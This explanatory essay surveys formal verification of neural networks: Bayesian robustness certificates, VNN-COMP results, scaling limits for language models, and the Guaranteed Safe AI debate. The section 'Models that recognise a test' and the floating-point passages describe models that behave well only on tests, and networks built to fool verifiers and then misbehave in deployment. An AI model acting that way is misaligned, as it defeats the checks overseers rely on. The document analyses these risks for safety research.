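An average over the posterior can hide a minority of very bad outcomes. *Risk-Averse Certification of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) therefore bounds the average over only the worst share of cases, known in finance as conditional value at risk. Each output's score is the highest probability of any wrong class minus the probability of the correct one, so a negative score means a correct classification.

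On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, the average score under pixel noise was −0.19, which looks acceptable, but the average over the worst quarter of cases was 0.89, meaning the network was confidently wrong. Both figures are accurate to within 0.1 at a stated confidence level. For a digit classifier, reaching that accuracy at 95% confidence took 2,520 samples for the full average and 38,844 for the worst quarter.

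These guarantees are statistical. Zhang and colleagues sample the inputs as well as the weights, so the worst quarter is the worst quarter of randomly altered images. An attacker might find an image that the sampling would almost never produce.

### Are Bayesian networks robust by nature?

Some researchers have argued that Bayesian neural networks resist attack without special measures. Carbone and colleagues (2020) proved this for gradient-based attacks such as FGSM, under the idealised conditions of infinite data, infinitely wide networks and perfect training. In that setting, the gradients of the individual networks cancel out when averaged over the posterior, so the attacker has no direction to follow.

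In *Attacking Bayes* (2024), Feng and colleagues dispute that this holds in practice. They report that fairly simple attacks succeed against Bayesian networks trained with current approximations, including Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. Their results don't contradict the theorem, because no real network meets its conditions. The table above is also evidence against Bayesian networks being inherently robust, since an attack cut one network's accuracy from 96% to 40% and another's from 82% to 2%. The network with the wider posterior and two layers of 50 did better, at 70%, so posterior uncertainty may still help somewhat.

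Certified bounds hold regardless of who is right, because the weight-box algorithm takes any given posterior and checks all inputs in the region, including those that gradients don't lead to. If the networks are fragile, the proved lower bound is low.

### Whose probability is it?

The main objection to Bayesian guarantees is that they depend on a chosen prior and an approximate posterior. They measure probability under that posterior rather than how often the model will fail. Suppose that in the one-weight example a better approximation would have given a standard deviation of 0.2 instead of 0.1. The true probabilistic robustness would then be 0.841, and the proof of the certified 0.954 would be correct only for the less accurate posterior.

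The choice of approximation matters in practice. Cardelli and colleagues used all three approximations to train networks of the same design to tell ones from sevens, and reached similar accuracies. With Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, robustness declined smoothly as the region grew, but with dropout it fell abruptly from 1 to 0, as it would for a nearly deterministic network.

If a system makes its decisions by averaging over the approximate posterior, that distribution is part of the system, so decision robustness describes what the system will output, whether or not a better posterior exists. A system that averages over a few random draws only approximates the decision that the proof covers. This argument doesn't justify treating probabilistic robustness as a forecast. A value of 0.977 is a frequency only if the system draws a new network each time, and even then it measures only how often the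 drawn network is safe on this one region.

In *Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021), Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues go further and change the distribution of the weights. They point out that a normal distribution gives some probability to every possible weight, so there is nearly always some chance of an unsafe output, and that even 99.9% safety would be too little for a fleet of millions of vehicles. They therefore verify a box of weights and reject any draw outside it. In the one-weight example, this would mean rejecting 4.6% of draws, and every network used would then be safe.

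They apply this to controllers that act repeatedly. To show that a controller stays safe indefinitely, they look for a set of states that contains every starting state and no unsafe state, and that the system can never leave while the weights stay inside the box. The proof assumes the system's governing equations are known.

Wicker and colleagues (2024) study the opposite case, where the environment is unknown and a Bayesian neural network learns to predict it from recorded interactions. In her lecture, Kwiatkowska presented this work as a step from single predictions to sequences of predictions. The guarantee is a lower bound on the reach-avoid probability, which is the chance that the controller reaches a goal within a fixed number of steps without entering an unsafe state, such as a collision with an obstacle. The team also uses these probabilities to design controllers.

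The objection applies fully here. The posterior now describes the surroundings, but their actual behaviour is not sampled from it, and an engineer cannot reject behaviour that turns out to be dangerous. If the data contain no icy roads, for example, a certified probability of 0.95 may be a poor guide to how often the vehicle will crash on one.

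## What can such verification guarantee for advanced AI?

The guarantees described so far concern networks with one narrow task, such as classifying a sign or advising a pilot. Large language models, which write text and increasingly operate other software, are far bigger, and their correct outputs are much harder to define. Four things limit what proofs can establish about them: the size of network a verifier can handle, the inputs a proof covers, the lack of specifications, and differences between the network in the proof and the one that runs.

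### How large a network can a verifier handle?

The best evidence comes from VNN-COMP, an annual competition whose organisers run each team's verifier on cloud computers of equal cost, with a time limit for every problem. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The tool combines linear bounds with case splitting and runs on a graphics processor.

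The largest network in the competition was VGG16, with 138 million parameters. In 2017, DLV could search only selected activations in one of VGG16's layers. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of the competition's specifications for the network. These range from changes to a single pixel to changes in all 150,528 input values. But Moonshot's open language model Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters, over 7,000 times as many as VGG16.

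A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The competition's vision transformers have fewer than 80,000 parameters, yet α,β-CROWN settled only 123 of the 200 problems on them. Transformers, the architecture behind language models, multiply together quantities that all depend on the input, and tight bounds on such products are hard to compute. The team that set these problems had removed those that a simple method could prove, so α,β-CROWN would settle a larger share on randomly chosen images. A rival tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but there was little chance of exposing a false proof because the team had also removed images with known adversarial examples, and ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks.

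The table shows how many problems α,β-CROWN settled on some of the larger or harder benchmarks. The earlier figures are from Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Settled in 2025 | Settled in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 138 million | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 175 of 200 | 177 of 200 |
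| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 129 of 200 | 160 of 200 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 43 of 45 | 36 of 45 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 125 of 200 | 123 of 200 |
| Networks trained for certification | not listed | not included | 38 of 60 |

In 2025 the same tool settled 95% of the main track, but the 2026 track included several harder benchmarks. The images also differ between years, so small changes in the results mean little. In both years, tools settled traffic sign problems only by finding counterexamples, and none proved that any sign was robust.

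Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but it then loses accuracy. The last row of the table uses six networks trained this way with current methods. On CIFAR-10, one of them classified 57% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN, given up to 1,000 seconds per image, could certify 35% against changes of up to 8/255 in each value.

Verification also faces a theoretical obstacle. Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that deciding whether a counterexample exists for a ReLU network is NP-complete. A computer can check a proposed counterexample quickly, but a method that could always quickly decide whether one exists would also quickly solve many other hard problems. One VNN-COMP benchmark illustrates this connection by turning a logical formula with v variables and c clauses (conditions such as "p or q or not r") into a network with v inputs and c + 2v hidden neurons. An input that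 violates the specification exists exactly when some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause.

No known method solves all such problems in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size. Many researchers assumed that the worst cases need exponential time, an assumption called the Exponential Time Hypothesis. According to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), an OpenAI model refuted it in October 2026 with a machine-checked proof. But a running time can be less than exponential and still far too long, so the refutation does not by itself provide a fast verifier. For now, the verifiers that scale to large networks are usually sound but incomplete, according to *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026).

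GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens (words or pieces of words), so there are about 4 × 10³⁷ possible texts of just eight tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that a sound verifier that can only feed in texts and observe the outputs must, in the worst case, try all of them. The paper also gives reasons not to rely on Lipschitz constants, which the Oxford grid method needed. These constants limit how fast outputs change when the vectors representing words change, rather than when the wording changes, and the limits become looser with each layer.

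A verifier can instead use the network's internal structure. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies this approach to next-token choice in the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2. It verified 40% of the samples at a radius of 0.002. However, its bounds include a safety multiplier of 2, chosen because 1.5 had let through some false verdicts. The larger multiplier let through none in 450 trials, which is good experimental evidence but not a proof. Also, a region this small around the vectors for one prompt probably contains no other prompt, because words do not vary continuously.

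One way around the problem of scale is to verify a smaller network. VNN-COMP includes a network with about 4,000 parameters that sorts sentences, for example by whether a user is asking if they are talking to a machine. The team behind it suggests that such verified networks could screen the inputs to larger systems. The verifier α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 problems and found a counterexample in 662 of them. But even a perfect filter only restricts which inputs reach the large model and doesn't show how the model will respond to those it lets through.

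### Wrong verdicts

A proof is only as reliable as the program that produces it. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition gave at least one wrong or unsupported answer. α,β-CROWN gave one, NeuralSAT gave 94, and Agate gave 955, partly because of a late bug in how it wrote out counterexamples. These counts include both false proofs and invalid counterexamples, but only a false proof would mislead someone into thinking a network is safe.

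The 2025 results show clearer evidence of conflict. On CIFAR-100, the tool NNV reported proofs for 190 of 200 problems, while α,β-CROWN reported counterexamples to 29, so at least 19 problems received both verdicts. NNV includes a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the conflict.

Competition organisers can detect a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample or they already know the answer. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, therefore constructed 225 problems whose robustness they had proved mathematically. Some of their networks contain pairs of neurons whose difference is ReLU(s + b) − ReLU(s + c), with b greater than c. The difference is never negative, but a verifier that bounds the two terms separately may allow negative values, just as interval arithmetic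 added two worst cases that could not happen together. α,β-CROWN proved 193 of the 225 problems within ten minutes each, and Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, proved 122.

Several verifiers also reported counterexamples that cannot exist, for instance when the region's radius was 99.9% of the exact distance to the nearest class change. Troxell and colleagues found the more dangerous error in a separate test with networks known not to be robust, where a bug caused a popular verifier to certify some of them as robust. Its developers have since fixed the bug.

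The competition's organisers hope eventually to require every tool to output a proof that another program can check. A checker can be much simpler than a verifier, so it is less likely to contain bugs.

### How much does one proof cover?

Suppose a certificate covers changes of up to 2/255 in every value of a 28 by 28 pixel colour image. The image has 2,352 values, and each can take five levels, so the certified region contains 5²³⁵², or about 10¹⁶⁴⁴, images. No test could cover them all. But there are 256²³⁵², or about 10⁵⁶⁶⁴, possible images of this size, so the certificate covers only about one in 10⁴⁰²⁰ of them.

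That fraction exaggerates the problem, because nearly all the other images are meaningless noise. The more important problem is that the region usually doesn't contain the images the system will encounter. Two photographs of a road sign taken a second apart will normally differ by more than two brightness levels somewhere, so a certificate for one does not cover the other. Certificates for test images, such as those for traffic signs, therefore show how often the network is robust on images of that kind, but do not prove that it will be robust on the next one. A system could compute a new certificate for each image as it arrives and switch to a fallback when the proof fails, but a proof that takes 100 seconds is too slow for a car.

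Complete coverage is possible when the input consists of only a few numbers, but nobody has a comparably short description of the inputs to a language model. The aircraft networks that Katz and colleagues studied take five numbers as input. Some of the original proofs took days, but α,β-CROWN settled all 186 specifications in the 2026 competition with a limit of 116 seconds each. It also settled all 12 problems in another benchmark, which covers every state of a controller within stated limits and describes each state with two to six numbers.

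### Nobody has a formula for "harmless"

For a language model, even local robustness is hard to define. Inserting "not" into a request changes only a few characters but should change the answer, while a complete rewording may keep the meaning. The sentence-sorting benchmark works around this. Its designers automatically generated rewordings of each sentence, used another language model to turn each rewording into 30 numbers, and defined the region to verify as the smallest box containing all the results. A proof covers every point in the box, including points that correspond to no sentence, but a rewording that wasn't generated may fall outside it. The proof also doesn't cover the language model that produced the numbers.

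Correctness is even harder to specify. No known formula determines whether a text or a series of actions is harmless or honest. The same dosage instructions may help a nurse and endanger someone else, and whether a statement is honest depends on what the speaker believes as well as on the words. An engineer could train a second network to score texts for harm and use its score as the specification. But a proof that every output scores below some threshold would not show that every output is harmless, and the second network may have adversarial examples of its own.

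Some important properties can be defined exactly, such as never advising "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close ahead. Verification is therefore most useful where a narrow property matters a great deal. It can't replace judgement about whether a general-purpose assistant behaves well.

### Rounding errors

Most verifiers reason about real numbers, but computers round. In the common 32-bit format, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000, so subtracting 100,000,000 afterwards gives 0, while subtracting it first gives 1. Machines can add numbers in different orders, so the same network can give different outputs on different machines. Kaulen and colleagues encountered this in 2025, when some counterexamples worked on one machine but not on another.

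In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) found adversarial examples in regions that a complete verifier had certified as robust. They also built networks that made an incomplete verifier return false results.

Some verifiers round their own calculations conservatively, so that their bounds always contain the network's exact real-number output. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) prove in *No Soundness in the Real World* that these bounds need not contain the output that the deployed network computes. They built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their outputs accordingly, and all the verifiers they tested were vulnerable to them.

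For an ordinary network, a safety margin can solve the problem of rounding errors. If the correct class leads by at least 0.5 throughout the region, and rounding can change that lead by at most 0.001, the proof also holds for the deployed network. But someone must establish the 0.001 limit for the hardware in use, and a network designed to amplify rounding errors may not have such a small limit.

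### Models that recognise a test

Despite these limits, a proof can rule out bad behaviour that tests would miss. If a model can distinguish test inputs from real ones, it might behave well only on the tests, so even millions of good results are weak evidence. A sound verifier cannot prove the region safe if the model behaves badly on any input in it, whatever triggers that behaviour.

A VNN-COMP benchmark tests something similar on a small scale. Its designers hid counterexamples in networks so that standard attacks, which follow the network's gradients, would miss them. In 2026 a baseline tool that relies on such an attack found none, while α,β-CROWN found 45 in 60 problems.

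This protection covers only inputs inside the verified region. A proof about prompts of up to eight tokens does not rule out a trigger in the ninth. A network can also behave differently in deployment than under the verifier's arithmetic, as the networks built by Szász and colleagues do. A model that could detect its hardware in this way could pass verification and then misbehave.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

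Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose a much broader use of proofs in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Their plan combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings, and the specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces an auditable certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be a limit on the probability of harm.

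The Oxford methods would mainly contribute to the verifier. The group's reach-avoid guarantees are a small-scale version of the whole plan, with a Bayesian neural network as the world model and a collision-free route to the goal as the specification. In her 2025 lecture, Kwiatkowska gave another example, in which a vehicle approaches a pedestrian. A neural network trained on video predicts whether the pedestrian intends to cross, and an algorithm works out how the vehicle should change speed to minimise the chance of a crash. As a precaution, the algorithm models the pedestrian as knowing everything and trying to cause a crash. It uses preimages to divide the possible positions into regions within which the network's prediction is the same.

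Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs give strong guarantees about symbols, such as computer programs, but not about the physical world. Proving that a new molecule is harmless, for instance, would require a far more detailed model of the human body than anyone has, and precise measurements of the body's initial state. He thought most of the gravest threats from AI were too complex to model in this way, and doubted that advances in AI would change this soon enough.

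Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that its proponents never promised guarantees independent of a model. She argues that a world model can be incomplete if its assumptions about what it leaves out are cautious, and that early applications can concentrate on areas that engineers already know how to model. This is a good answer to the charge that the plan is incoherent, but it concedes much of Dickson's point, because an error in the world model can make a valid proof irrelevant.

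VNN-COMP's power-grid benchmark is evidence for both sides. Its networks predict the settings of a power system, and the verified program includes the equations for alternating current, which serve as a world model. The specification limits how far the settings may violate constraints on lines and generators. α,β-CROWN settled 68 of the 69 problems. But the benchmark's designers acknowledge that the way they vary demand "does not exactly match physical laws". No equations like those for alternating current describe how a persuasive text affects its readers.

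### Proofs about software that AI writes

Formal proof has advanced faster for ordinary software. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes a project with Theorem, a partner, in which Anthropic's model Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Such work used to be extremely slow. The proof for the seL4 operating system kernel took 20 person-years. One of the results Anthropic lists is a proof that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

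These proofs are about code, which has a defined meaning, and a memory error has an exact definition. They establish nothing about how Claude behaves. They also don't require anyone to trust Claude, because a separate program checks each step. People still have to read what each theorem states, because a correct proof of the wrong property doesn't help.

This kind of proof could eventually make neural network verifiers more reliable. Wehbe and Bak built Vibecheck, the runner-up in VNN-COMP 2026, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. It settled only 56 fewer main-track problems than the winner and had no recorded wrong answers. A proof that such a verifier is sound would be stronger evidence than these test results.

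### Kwiatkowska's own assessment

In the same lecture, Kwiatkowska said that AI models are becoming more complex, with "take up of certification lagging behind". She listed scale among the challenges, for both properties and architectures. She also thought AI systems would probably have to act as assistants, with people involved in decisions.

Kwiatkowska would ideally replace pixel-based regions with ones based on meaning, such as all views of a sign from slightly different angles. One VNN-COMP benchmark comes closer to this by deriving its regions from the movement of a camera in a room. The verifier α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the benchmark's 100 specifications, but the camera movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre.

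Kwiatkowska also thinks safety requires more than verification. She called for integrated processes of validation and safety assurance. She and Zhang had already argued in 2023 that these processes need appropriate regulation and clear accountability. Because certification is expensive, they recommend it for safety-critical and security-critical uses.

Kwiatkowska has also studied whether training can produce robust networks, so that developers need not retrain after a failed proof. Her definition of robust learning is stricter than local robustness because it requires the network to give the true answer at every point in the region. Gourdeau, Kwiatkowska and colleagues proved in 2019 that no algorithm can efficiently and robustly learn any non-trivial concept in this sense without assumptions about how the data are distributed. Efficient learning is possible for simple concepts under some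 distributions, such as the uniform distribution.

Her work with Kleine Buening and others concerns the people whose judgements shape an AI system. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training steers the model towards the ones they prefer. They therefore have a reason to exaggerate their preferences. Suppose three people want a caution level of 2, 4 and 6 on a ten-point scale, and the system uses the average, which is 4. If the third person claims to want 10, the average rises to 5.3, closer to that person's real preference. If the system used the median instead, the result would stay at 4 and exaggerating would not help.

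A method is strategyproof if nobody can benefit by misreporting their preferences. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues show that existing methods lack this property. They propose a method based on medians that is approximately strategyproof and, under certain assumptions about the data, approaches the best policy as the numbers of people and samples grow. They also prove that with k people, any fully strategyproof method must in the worst case perform k times worse than the best policy. Strategyproofness concerns people's incentives, so it doesn't show that the trained model is honest or harmless.
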